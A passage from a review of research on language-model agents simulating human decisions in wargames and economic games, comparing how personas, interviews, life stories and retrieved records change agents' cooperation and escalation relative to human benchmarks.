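Rivera and colleagues did not include human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. By the second of two moves, an autonomous US weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Each team chose from 21 actions across the two moves.

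For each simulated team, a single model wrote a discussion between six players and then gave the team's decision. GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the experts did for 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models were not closer to the experts by this measure. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the autonomous weapon to select targets.

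The simulated discussions had the same agreeable tone as the chatrooms. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach an agreement through discussion. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". Yet longer discussions led to more aggressive decisions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts without discussion, and closer to them with it. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer.

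Aggressiveness here is the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Longer discussions also led the teams to choose more actions overall, which may explain part of the increase.

Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath also made no statistically significant difference to the models' output. Personality did affect some outcomes in the jersey disputes, perhaps because each negotiator there was a separate agent. When one model writes all six players' lines, their characters may blend together.

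### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. He ran 21 games, 18 between different models and three in which a model played itself. Both leaders moved at the same time. Each turn, they announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

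At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model's percentages are based on only 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself. The game included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, so Gemini was the only model that chose one. Some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidents.

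No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in scenarios without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in scenarios with one. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference.

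These rates of nuclear use are far above anything in history, but the game gave the models strong reasons to escalate. It declared a winner, and GPT-5.2, which held back when there was no deadline, lost all of those games against other models. The prompt also shaped the leaders' characters, describing one as unpredictable. Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and a warning that the opportunity might not return. The experiment had no human players under the same instructions, so it can't show how much more aggressive the models were than people would have been.

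### How a polite model can escalate

Agents can use agreeable language without acting cooperatively because the language and the actions may concern different people. The players in Lamparth and colleagues' discussions were agreeable to their teammates, but their decisions affected China. If one player suggests gathering intelligence and another suggests a cyberattack, teammates who dislike disagreement may adopt both. This would explain why longer discussions produced more actions. In a human team, an objection might have eliminated one of the two proposals.

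Helping the user is also different from cooperating with an opponent. Tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, and in these games the instructions were to defend a nation or a bank. Refusing to concede therefore helps the person who wrote the prompt, regardless of its effect on the other side. In the chatrooms, by contrast, the agents had no interests to defend. Giving the same agents a chat topic in one condition and conflicting goals in another would test this explanation.

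Training may also affect wording more than choices. Raters mostly judge ordinary answers, which can show a calm and considerate tone but don't involve the consequences of military action. When GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes in Payne's simulation, it described the move as "controlled" and "strictly limited". It also specified that the strikes should avoid population centres, so it showed some restraint in its choice as well as its wording. But a program that scored only the tone of its explanation would not have detected the nuclear attack.

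The models' training data may also contribute. Rivera and colleagues suggest that research on international relations focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they de-escalate. They haven't tested this explanation, and it wouldn't account for why GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 behaved so differently.

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline to RLHF, which he thinks raises the threshold for escalation without removing the option. He acknowledges that outsiders can't prove this. Claude and Gemini are also preference-tuned but escalated with or without a deadline, so preference tuning doesn't always produce such restraint.

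## Personas built from measured traits, interviews and life stories

An experiment can show whether data about a person makes an agent more realistic only if it compares that agent with agents given less data about that person. The jersey disputes included no such comparison, but several other experiments have made one using trait scores, interviews and life stories, and measured how the extra detail changed the agents' play in economic games.

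### Trait scores in the ultimatum game

In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) had agents play a one-round ultimatum game over 100 coins worth 10 cents each. The agents' traits came from Econographics, a survey in which 1,000 people in the United States made choices with real money at stake. The economists who ran the survey derived 21 measures from those choices, including altruism, trust, patience, risk aversion and readiness to punish, and found that they form six groups of positively correlated measures.

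Each agent stood in for one respondent, and its prompt had four parts:

1. The persona, which included the respondent's measured values on the traits.
2. The rules of the game, in the same words that human players had read.
3. The request for a decision.
4. The required format of the answer.

The full persona included all 21 measures, along with the respondent's age, gender, country and score on a short reasoning test. A shorter version used six measures, one from each group. Neither version specified what to do in this particular game. If a respondent strongly disliked having less than others, the model still had to predict from its training whether such a person would turn down 30 coins out of 100.

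The human benchmark came from an earlier experiment, and the responder agents all judged 1,000 offers sampled from it. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the agents' behaviour and people's, in hundredths, so lower numbers mean a closer match:

| Model and role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
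| Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o, responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

Personas built from measured traits brought every model closer to human behavior in both roles. The distance fell by 24 to 69% for responders but only 13 to 33% for proposers. Responders may be easier to improve because several of the measured traits, such as reciprocity and dislike of inequality, nearly describe their decision. A proposer also has to guess what the other player will accept.

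More traits did not always help. Gemini did worse with 21 traits than with six, both as proposer and as responder, and the extra 15 made no real difference for Claude as proposer. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that Gemini interprets each trait too literally, which would explain why its responders rejected too many offers with all 21.

The distances are useful only for comparing conditions, because they are probably not measured as fractions of the pot. On that scale, a distance of 0.01 would equal one coin. Without a persona, Gemini offered 40 coins almost every time, while people tend to offer close to 50, so its distance should be several coins instead of 1.49.

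#### More generous offers and more rejections

Adding the traits raised the most common offer from about 40 coins to 50 in both GPT-4o and Gemini. Both models had been less generous than people, so this brought them closer to the human level. Claude's offers had peaked at 50 and now spread out below it, as people's do. Gemini's stayed bunched around a single value.

Without personas, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins when acting as responders. With traits, they behaved more like people, rejecting more of the low offers and accepting gradually more often as offers grew. This change is harder to describe in terms of cooperation, because an agent that accepts 25 coins may be accommodating or may prefer 25 coins to nothing, and the results don't show which tendency the traits corrected.

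It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the survey data. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. The offers of a thousand proposers with identical prompts could therefore hardly differ, and any thousand different personas would probably have produced more varied offers, even without real data. Giving some agents random trait scores would have separated the effect of real data from the effect of varied prompts. The Econographics respondents also never played in the benchmark experiment, so the study can't show whether an agent given a particular person's scores plays like that person.

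### Greedy agents that settle for less

If models resist extreme roles, agents based on very selfish or very generous people will be too moderate. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied o3's failure to share information, tested this in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, using invented dispositions instead of measured ones. In each game, a proposer and a responder divided $10, and a responder who rejected an offer could receive another, for up to five rounds. The researchers told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, and ran all nine pairings ten times for each combination of six models and five styles of reasoning, for a total of 2,700 simulations.

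The researchers judged from earlier studies of the ultimatum game that a greedy proposer should open by claiming at least 70% of the pot and a selfless one at most 30%. A greedy responder should end up with at least 60% and a selfless one with at most 40%. These thresholds are informed guesses, since nobody asked people to play the same roles.

Greedy proposers followed their instructions at the start, choosing a strategy labelled greedy or very greedy for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games. Yet they settled for 60 to 64% of the pot on average, which Yadav and colleagues present as falling short of the expected 70%. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because 70% was the standard for opening claims and the lower figure includes later concessions. A greedy person might well ask for 70% and accept 62% after a refusal.

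The agents probably still fall somewhat short of their personas. In a regression, greedy agents' opening claims missed the expected range by about 0.62 (apparently dollars) more than fair agents' claims missed an even split. Selfless proposers missed their expected range by a similar amount, 0.58, by keeping too much. Selfless responders also received slightly too much when they accepted offers they classed as unfavourable, averaging $4.37 when the standard allowed at most $4.

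The researchers suggest that training on human preferences makes models cooperative and so tempers extreme roles. A general pull towards cooperation could explain why greedy agents claimed too little, but not why selfless agents weren't generous enough, since it should have made generosity easy for them. A pull towards equal shares explains both results. The researchers acknowledge that they tested no base models, so neither explanation establishes that preference tuning is responsible. It is also unclear whether the instructions brought cooperation closer to the human level, because no people played this version of the game.

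### Interviews with 1,052 people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for a two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer. The interviewer used questions from the American Voices Project, a sociological study, and began by asking participants to tell the story of their lives. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then filled in surveys and played five economic games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the entire transcript in a model's prompt and asked the model to respond as that person would.

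The agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, 68.85% of the time. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The ratio of these two figures gives the best-known result, that the agents were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

These agents ran on GPT-4o. In November 2026 the researchers released a revision that uses Claude Opus 5.5 and scores 150 survey questions. The error in the games is the average difference between the agent's choice and the participant's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

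| What the agent knew | Survey answers matched | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| The participant's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Agents built from interviews predicted survey answers 9 percentage points more accurately than agents built from demographic details such as age, race and party, but they were no more accurate in the games. Predicting the average choice for everyone in the games would have given an error of 0.28, about the same as the error of any of the agents.

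The transcripts contain much more about the survey questions than about the games. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. People's accounts of their lives seldom indicate how much money they would entrust to a stranger in a game.

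The 2024 version reported a more promising correlation of 0.66 between agents and participants in the games. But the researchers calculated it across each person's five choices, so an agent could score well just by knowing which games usually bring out larger amounts. In the revision, they also tested whether agents could predict who gives more within a single game. The average correlation was 0.11 for agents built from interviews and 0.04 for those built from demographic details, compared with 0.44 between participants' own choices two weeks apart.

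#### Too cooperative in one game, too selfish in two others

The average error hides a large change in how much the agents cooperated. The revision gives these levels for three of the games:

| What the agent knew | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Trust game: share sent | Public goods: share contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Demographic details | 98% | 54% | 56% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote | 93% | 59% | 61% |
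| The interview | 75% | 51% | 54% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 70% | 52% | 56% |
| People | 64% | 68% | 74% |

Claude Opus 5.5 agents given only demographic details had a strong cooperative bias in the prisoner's dilemma and the opposite bias in the other two games. Across the three games, these agents and people both average 69%, so a single cooperation score would have shown no bias. The interview agents average 60%, which would wrongly suggest that interviews only made the agents less like people.

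In the prisoner's dilemma, interviews reduced the agents' excess cooperation relative to people from 34 percentage points to 11, and adding the survey answers reduced it to 6. In the other games, agents stayed close to the half-and-half choice that the model made when it knew nothing about the person. Interviews lowered the amounts slightly, which moved them further from the human level.

The interview agents defected in the prisoner's dilemma about as often as participants did, but their choices had a correlation of only 0.08 with those of the individuals they simulated. This explains how the cooperation rate could become more realistic while the average error did not fall. If 64% of people cooperate, agents that always cooperate are wrong about 36% of them. Agents that cooperate at random 70% of the time are wrong about 44% (0.64 × 0.30 + 0.36 × 0.70). The second set is better for simulating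 a realistic population, despite its higher error.

It is less clear why the interviews reduced cooperation. They may have given the model evidence that some people are wary or self-interested, or any long text about a particular person may have weakened the model's tendency to cooperate. Giving each agent somebody else's interview would help to distinguish these explanations. If the population's cooperation rate fell just as much, the drop would not depend on matching each agent to its own participant.

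Park and colleagues conclude that richer information did not reduce "hyper-rationality", their term for choices that are closer than people's to whatever earns the most money. Their index counts only deviations in that direction, so it was unaffected by the improvement in the prisoner's dilemma, where agents had deviated the other way by cooperating too much. In the public goods game, agents with both interviews and survey answers contributed 18 points less than people. Divided by five games, that shortfall accounts for 0.036 of their total score of 0.043. When the researchers counted deviations in both directions, interviews and survey answers together closed 42% of the gap between the demographic agents and people, with nearly all of the improvement in the prisoner's dilemma.

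Hyper-rationality also poorly describes the agents' behavior in the trust game. Trustees returned 47% of the tripled amount on average, so investors got back $1.41 for every dollar they sent and would have earned the most by sending everything. Agents that sent half were more cautious than people and earned less as a result.

The interviews also made the agents' choices more varied, though still less varied than people's. In a typical game, the spread of choices was 26% of the human spread for agents given only demographic details, 43% for those given interviews, and 55% for those given interviews and survey answers.

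Training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' answers lowered the error in the games to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same choice for nearly every participant. The trained model sent 90% of its endowment in the trust game and contributed 90% to the public good, which was too much in both games, whereas the prompted agents had given too little.

### Invented life stories and party loyalty

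In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used life stories to simulate a more specific behaviour, favouritism towards one's own political party. They reran four experiments in which Americans divided $10 or ten raffle tickets with someone they knew only as a Democrat or a Republican. The experiments were dictator games from 2014 and 2019 and trust games from 2015 and 2019. In all four, people gave more to supporters of their own party than to supporters of the other, a difference called the partisan gap.

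A base model wrote the life stories by answering questions from the American Voices Project, the same source that Park and colleagues used for their interviews with real people. One story describes an 18-year-old from Maryville whose father works at a steel mill and whose mother is a nurse. A tuned model filtered out text that contradicted itself or didn't read like an interview. The researchers then paired each participant in the original experiments with the invented person whose demographic details were closest, so the demographic profile used for matching was the only real data about an individual.

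Two further techniques kept the agent in its role. The prompt set the date by including a question about the current year, answered with the year of the original experiment. Consistency filtering repeated the persona's identity and party during the simulation and removed implausible responses.

The table shows results for the base version of Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, which had a life story in every case. "Average given" weights the four combinations of giver's and receiver's party equally, and all amounts are out of ten:

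| Experiment | Gap: story only | Gap: with date and reminders | Gap: people | Average given: story only | Average given: with date and reminders | Average given: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, 2014 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 4.15 | 3.90 | 3.18 |
| Dictator, 2019 | 1.14 | 2.38 | 2.40 | 3.34 | 3.62 | 3.83 |
| Trust, 2015 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Trust, 2019 | 1.12 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 4.48 | 4.12 | 3.85 |

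With the date and the reminders, the partisan gap came close to the human one in all four experiments. Overall generosity also moved towards the human level each time, from above in two experiments and from below in the other two, but this improvement was much less complete. In the 2014 dictator game, the agents reproduced people's favouritism almost exactly but still gave 0.72 too much on average, which a study reporting only the gap would have missed.

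Adding only the date did not reliably help. In the 2014 game it shrank the gap from 0.33 to 0.14, further from the human 0.67, although the paper says that either the date or reminders alone bring the dictator results closer to people's. Reminders alone widened the gap by more than the date did in three of the four experiments, and the two were about equal in the fourth.

The close agreement may also be due to the models' training data containing the results, since all four human experiments had appeared in journals by 2021, before the developers trained these models. Reproducing the results of an experiment run after the training cutoff would be more convincing.

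#### The wording of the instructions

The partisan gap among human players in the dictator game grew from 0.67 in 2014 to 2.40 in 2019. The researchers who ran the later experiment suspected that hostility between the parties had increased. But the two experiments also used different instructions and recruited participants differently, so Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, instructions and participants.

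In the simulations, switching to the later instructions widened the gap by 1.18 on average, while moving the date to 2019 widened it by 0.40. Changing the participants made almost no difference. The later instructions ended with a question about how much to send to the other player, who was identified only by party, in capital letters. In the trust games, the wording again had a larger effect than the year, but the difference was smaller (0.41 against 0.16).

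A simulation can't establish why people behaved differently, since the model may react to capital letters more strongly than people do. Running the 2014 and 2019 instructions side by side with new participants would settle the question. If wording does affect people this much, a human benchmark applies only to the exact instructions that produced it.

### Life stories or untuned models?

Only base models played these games. Moon and colleagues chose them because they expect post-training to replace the many voices in the pretraining data with a single helpful one. As evidence, they report that perplexity on Reddit conversations was typically 50 to 100% higher for tuned models than for their base versions. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Tuned models are therefore worse at predicting what people write online, but this doesn't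 establish that they are worse at predicting how much people give away.

The comparison with simpler personas helps to isolate the contribution of the life stories. The researchers gave the same base models the participants' demographic details in three formats: questions and answers, a biography in the first person and one in the second person. These agents also had the date and the reminders. Averaging the difference between the simulated and human partisan gaps over both parties and all four experiments gives these errors:

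| Base model | Best demographic format | Life story |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The life stories cut the error by about half in Mistral Small and by two-thirds or more in the other two models. They probably helped because a longer and more coherent description of a person gives a base model more to continue. The improvement can't come from avoiding post-training, because the models were the same in both columns, or from additional facts about the participants, because the stories were invented. The comparison covers only the partisan gap, so it doesn't show whether life stories also brought overall generosity closer to the human level than demographic details did.

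The effect of using base models is unknown, because no tuned model played the games. Testing the tuned versions of the same three models, once with demographic details and once with life stories, would show whether post-training makes the agents less realistic and whether a life story can compensate. Results from Claude Opus 5.5, a tuned model, suggest that it sometimes can, depending on the game. Real interviews removed two-thirds of the model's excess cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but left its trust and contributions too low.

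Using a base model did not guarantee a human level of generosity either. Given a life story but no date or reminders, Mistral Small gave away $4.15 of its $10 in the 2014 dictator game, while people gave $3.18. Preference tuning can't have caused the excess, because the model had not been preference-tuned.

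## Retrieved real-world data in the prompt

Retrieval adds only the passages that seem relevant to the decision, whereas an interview or a life story goes into the prompt whole, including the irrelevant parts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests using retrieval to add recent news when an interview is months or years old.

### From a store of records to a decision

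González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, used retrieval to build agents that represent six small-scale societies, such as the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Their method has five steps:

1. **Store.** A program runs a Google search for what characterises the society, downloads the top results and cuts the text into chunks of 2,000 words, with an overlap of 200 words.
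2. **Index.** A second model, called an embedding model, turns each chunk into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Search.** The program converts the query into numbers in the same way and picks the ten chunks closest to it.
4. **Prompt.** A language model condenses those chunks into a cultural profile, which goes into the agent's prompt.
5. **Decision.** The agent, in this case GPT-3.5, reads the profile and the rules of the game and answers as a typical member of the society.

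Many systems skip the profile and insert the passages directly, often with a new search before every decision. With or without a profile, the search finds text similar to the query, which may not be the most useful text. A query about whether to contribute to a shared pool could return an essay praising generosity instead of a table of what people gave.

### One decision with and without records

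In the earlier three-player public goods game, contributing a unit costs the contributor 0.4 overall. A hypothetical agent accepts this cost if it expects at least half of the other players to contribute. Without records, it estimates that 80% of people contribute, so it does too. If a search then returns 40 earlier decisions from the same game, in which people contributed only 12 times, the agent lowers its estimate to 30% and keeps its unit.

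In this version, the records changed the agent's beliefs about others, but they could have produced the same decision in two other ways. They may change the norm the agent follows, since keeping its unit may seem acceptable if most people keep theirs. They may also change its idea of the task, since a table of experimental results suggests that the job is to reproduce what a participant would do rather than answer as a good assistant would.

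If a thousand simulated agents read the same records and all apply the 50% threshold, none of them contributes, so accurate data could make the population cooperate too little instead of too much. If the agents instead try to imitate the participants, about 30% contribute, as in the records.

An experimenter could separate the records' effects on the agent's beliefs about others, its sense of the norm and its idea of the task. Telling the agent exactly how many others have contributed fixes its beliefs, so any remaining effect of the records must come from the norm or the task. A dictator game also rules out beliefs about the other player's move. To separate the norm from the task, the experimenter could keep the table's format but fill it with data on an unrelated choice, such as which of two colours people preferred. If contributions still fell, the format would have changed the agent's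 idea of the task. The invented cooperative rounds that raised cooperation in *The Memory Curse* could have worked in any of these ways.

### Paying what you want

*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieval helps models predict voluntary payments. The human data came from a survey of 522 Koreans aged 30 to 39 about a concert and an art exhibition. For each event, participants said whether they would attend at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could choose the price, and how much they would then pay. Paying more than necessary is a form of generosity, although the amount also depends on income and taste in music or art. The events were hypothetical, so generous answers cost the participants nothing.

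Each of the 522 participants had answered 65 survey questions, which covered income, spending, education, visits to cultural events and attitudes to the arts, and included a short quiz on composers and painters. Some questions were directly about generosity, such as whether the person feels guilty about paying less than an appropriate amount. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B each answered in Korean as every participant.

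The simplest prompt listed the survey answers. In another version, GPT-4o first rewrote them as a personal narrative. The researchers tried both versions with and without retrieval, and also added three similar participants' responses to the survey version. The table shows for how many of the 522 people each model got every answer right. The last three columns are averages over the three models:

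| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama | Qwen | Exact amount right | Same direction of effects | Overlap of significant traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 21 | 5 | 23 | 25.3% | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Survey answers, retrieval | 16 | 10 | 17 | 25.3% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Survey answers, three similar people | 9 | 4 | 4 | 16.5% | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Narrative | 1 | 2 | 7 | 24.1% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Narrative, retrieval | 5 | 10 | 9 | 26.2% | 0.84 | 0.43 |

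For individuals, retrieval didn't improve on the plain list of survey answers. With retrieval, Llama got five more people completely right, but GPT-4o got five fewer and Qwen six fewer. The share of amounts predicted exactly stayed the same. Narratives got fewer people completely right than the list did, and did about as well on amounts.

Retrieval improved the narrative version in all three models. It may have recovered details that were hard to find in a long essay, but Choi and colleagues don't describe what the retrieval searched. The narratives may also have been poor because some gave the participant the wrong gender. The prompt printed in the appendix specifies a fictional essay about a woman, but 254 of the participants were men. If the researchers used that prompt for everyone, almost half of the narratives could have had this error.

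Adding the responses of three similar people to the prompt is the method most like adding the records in the public goods example, and it lowered the share of amounts the models predicted exactly by almost nine percentage points. The models may have copied those people's prices, which would help only if similar people paid identical amounts.

The last two columns compare the real and simulated participants as groups. The researchers used regressions to estimate how traits such as education and moral attitudes relate to payment in each group. They checked how often the effects pointed in the same direction and how much the sets of statistically significant traits overlapped. Narratives with retrieval did best on the first measure and narratives alone on the second, so neither method was consistently better than the plain list. Few traits were significant, so adding or removing one can change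 the overlap a lot.

#### What the scores leave out

Some of the individual scores are no better than giving the same answer every time. Of the 522 participants, 409 were willing to attend the concert at a price of their choice, so always answering "yes" would have been right 78% of the time. (The paper's regression tables list 409 for the exhibition, but its percentages for the concert are possible only with 409.) Given the survey answers, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and Qwen 77%, and with retrieval both scored about 72%. Only Llama did better than always answering "yes", by about two points. For the exhibition, GPT-4o did clearly better than giving the same answer every time.

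The study also can't show whether the models were too generous, because it counts a prediction that is slightly too high as wrong, just like one that is far too low. The group measures don't show whether predictions are too high overall either. If a model doubled every participant's payment, each trait would still have an effect in the right direction.

One kind of real data, the participant's own answers to the earlier questions, did help. All the prompts in the table included these answers. In a separate comparison, the models got 25% of the amounts exactly right with them and only 11% without them. Part of this gain was automatic, because the earlier answers showed that the participant wanted to attend. Without them, a model could wrongly predict a refusal and so never name the right price.

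### Cooperation and conflict with retrieved documents

Controlled tests of how retrieval affects cooperation are few, and the closest ones compare agents that differ in more than the retrieved text.

González Bonorino and colleagues had their agents play dictator and ultimatum games and compared them with ChatGPT given no cultural profile. Without a profile, ChatGPT was consistently generous, more so than Western participants usually are. Agents representing the Machiguenga and the Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, acted more selfishly than those representing the Aché, who share their catch widely. Anthropologists have observed the same difference between these societies.

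This suggests that a profile can reduce a model's default generosity, but the retrieved text may not be responsible. The profiled agents were also told to answer as a member of a particular society. Testing an agent given only the name "Machiguenga" would show how much of the effect came from what GPT-3.5 already knew. The size of the effect is also hard to judge because agents answered yes or no to eleven possible splits, from 0 to 100%, so a dictator could approve several without revealing which it preferred.

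As responders in the ultimatum game, the agents rejected offers more often than real members of these societies did. The researchers suggest that the retrieved web pages may describe the communities as they are now, larger and more involved in markets than they were during the field experiments.

#### Party manifestos

Retrieved documents can also make an agent less willing to concede. In Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel's *Digital Pantheon* (2026), agents for three Flemish parties negotiated a government programme after the 2019 election. On each turn, a search added up to five passages from the party's manifesto to the agent's prompt to limit what it could give up. The paper describes models trained with RLHF as too neutral and agreeable to stay partisan, so the agents were also trained with SFT and DPO to defend their parties.

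The agents negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds, and the researchers ran the simulation three times. Another language model compared the results with the agreement the parties actually signed. It found 10% of the provisions in the real agreement and a further 36% in part.

Provisions taken directly from a manifesto at least partly matched the real agreement 53% of the time. Those that appeared in neither the manifestos nor the agents' opening positions matched only 25% of the time, often because the agents had invented budgets, percentages or deadlines. Retrieval didn't prevent such inventions, and about 29% of all provisions had no source in a manifesto.

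None of this shows that the agents made concessions the way real politicians did. The real agreement presumably drew on the same manifestos, so a program that copied promises from them without any negotiation might match it equally well. The experiment also didn't test the agents without retrieval or without the extra training, comparisons that Van Mulders and colleagues leave to future work.

*Retrieval-Augmented Simulacra* (Shimadzu, Utsuro and Kitayama, 2025) describes WarAgent, a simulation of states in which agents received background on each state's political system, military strength and resources. WarAgent produced diplomatic relations close to the historical ones, but the background may not explain this, because a model may already know from its training data how a famous war unfolded.

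#### Online communities

Shimadzu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in two simulated Japanese forums, one about the central bank and one about the baseball player Shohei Ohtani. In one condition, agents wrote without retrieved news. In the second, they all received the same three news summaries. In the third, each agent searched for articles suited to its own persona. People then rated the posts and the complete threads.

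The central bank forum required users to be courteous, so compliance with that rule gives a rough measure of agreeable language. Raters judged that posts fully complied 80% of the time without retrieval, 76% with shared summaries and 80% with individual searches. News therefore made little difference to the agents' courtesy, but it did affect how natural their conversations seemed. Threads written with individual searches scored up to 10% higher for naturalness than those in the other conditions, while threads written with shared summaries generally scored lowest. Agents given the same information may have had too little to tell each other.

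*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine open models could imitate real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. The study added one kind of information at a time and trained a classifier to tell the imitations from real replies. Adding a user's relevant past posts lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 10% in nearly all models, whereas a written description of the user made almost no difference. Even with the best combination of methods, toxicity and emotional tone helped distinguish the imitations from real replies.

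The versions that were hardest to tell apart from real users wrote replies that were less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20. These versions combined several methods, so retrieval may not have caused the fall. The fall matters for simulations of conflict, where an agent has to take the right side as well as write in the right style.

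*Simulating and Evaluating Generative Modeling and Collaborative Filtering in Complex Social Networks* (Dong and Mohd-Zaid, 2025) compared two ways of using a community's history: a language model that retrieved past discussions and a system that learned a numerical profile of each user. The learned profiles better reproduced patterns such as local influencers and echo chambers.

### When retrieval can work

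Retrieved text can help only if it adds relevant information that the model doesn't already have. In the payment study, the prompt already contained the person's full survey and several of their real answers, so retrieval had little to add. Past posts were more useful for imitating social media users because they showed how a person writes, which a general description can't. For cooperation, the most relevant records would presumably be choices that similar people made under the same rules. No experiment here compared prompts with and without such records in a social dilemma.

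Records in the prompt do not change the model's weights, so even relevant ones may have a limited effect. Suppose records lower an SFT model's cooperation rate from 80% to 30%. If preference tuning multiplies the odds of cooperating by 7.39, as in the earlier example with a β of 0.5, the tilt formula implies that the tuned model's rate falls only from 97% to 76%. This assumes that the reward favours cooperation just as strongly when the records are in the prompt. If the model learned in training to answer prediction questions accurately, records that make the task look like prediction could weaken the bias itself.

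Evidence from a different task suggests that some model behaviors persist when the prompt changes. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) tested models that wrote replies to 128 toxic messages. Replies from the versions without fine-tuning never exceeded the study's toxicity threshold, while training on Reddit conversations multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. This evidence is only loosely relevant to simulation, because a reply meant to calm a discussion should be polite.

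Retrieval can also put the answer to the test in the prompt. A web search about a society can return an article on the experiment the researchers want to reproduce, or a profile that describes the society's members as generous. The agent could then match the human results by reading them. Removing such pages helps only partly, since the model may have seen the same results in training.

Copying good records of people's past choices is a sensible way to predict what they will do under familiar rules. But researchers usually run policy simulations to predict what people would do under new rules, and there the records may be misleading. For example, contributions collected before fines were introduced don't show how people respond to fines.

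Altering the records can reveal copying. If an agent contributes 70% of the time after reading a false rate of 70%, and 30% after reading the true rate of 30%, its accuracy in the second case comes from the number in the prompt. González Bonorino and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which researchers build agents for a population that nobody has studied, record the agents' choices, and only then run the experiment with real people. Their Yanomami agents would be suitable, since the team found no earlier experiments of this kind with the Yanomami. Those agents were among the more selfish in the dictator game but often rejected low offers, and a field study could check both predictions.

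## Personal details in the prompt compared with training on human choices

Training a model on recorded human choices changes its weights, unlike putting personas, interviews or retrieved records in its prompt. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* tests both brief personal details and training on human choices, using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments that Marcel Binz and dozens of co-authors assembled.

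### How Psych-201 scores a model

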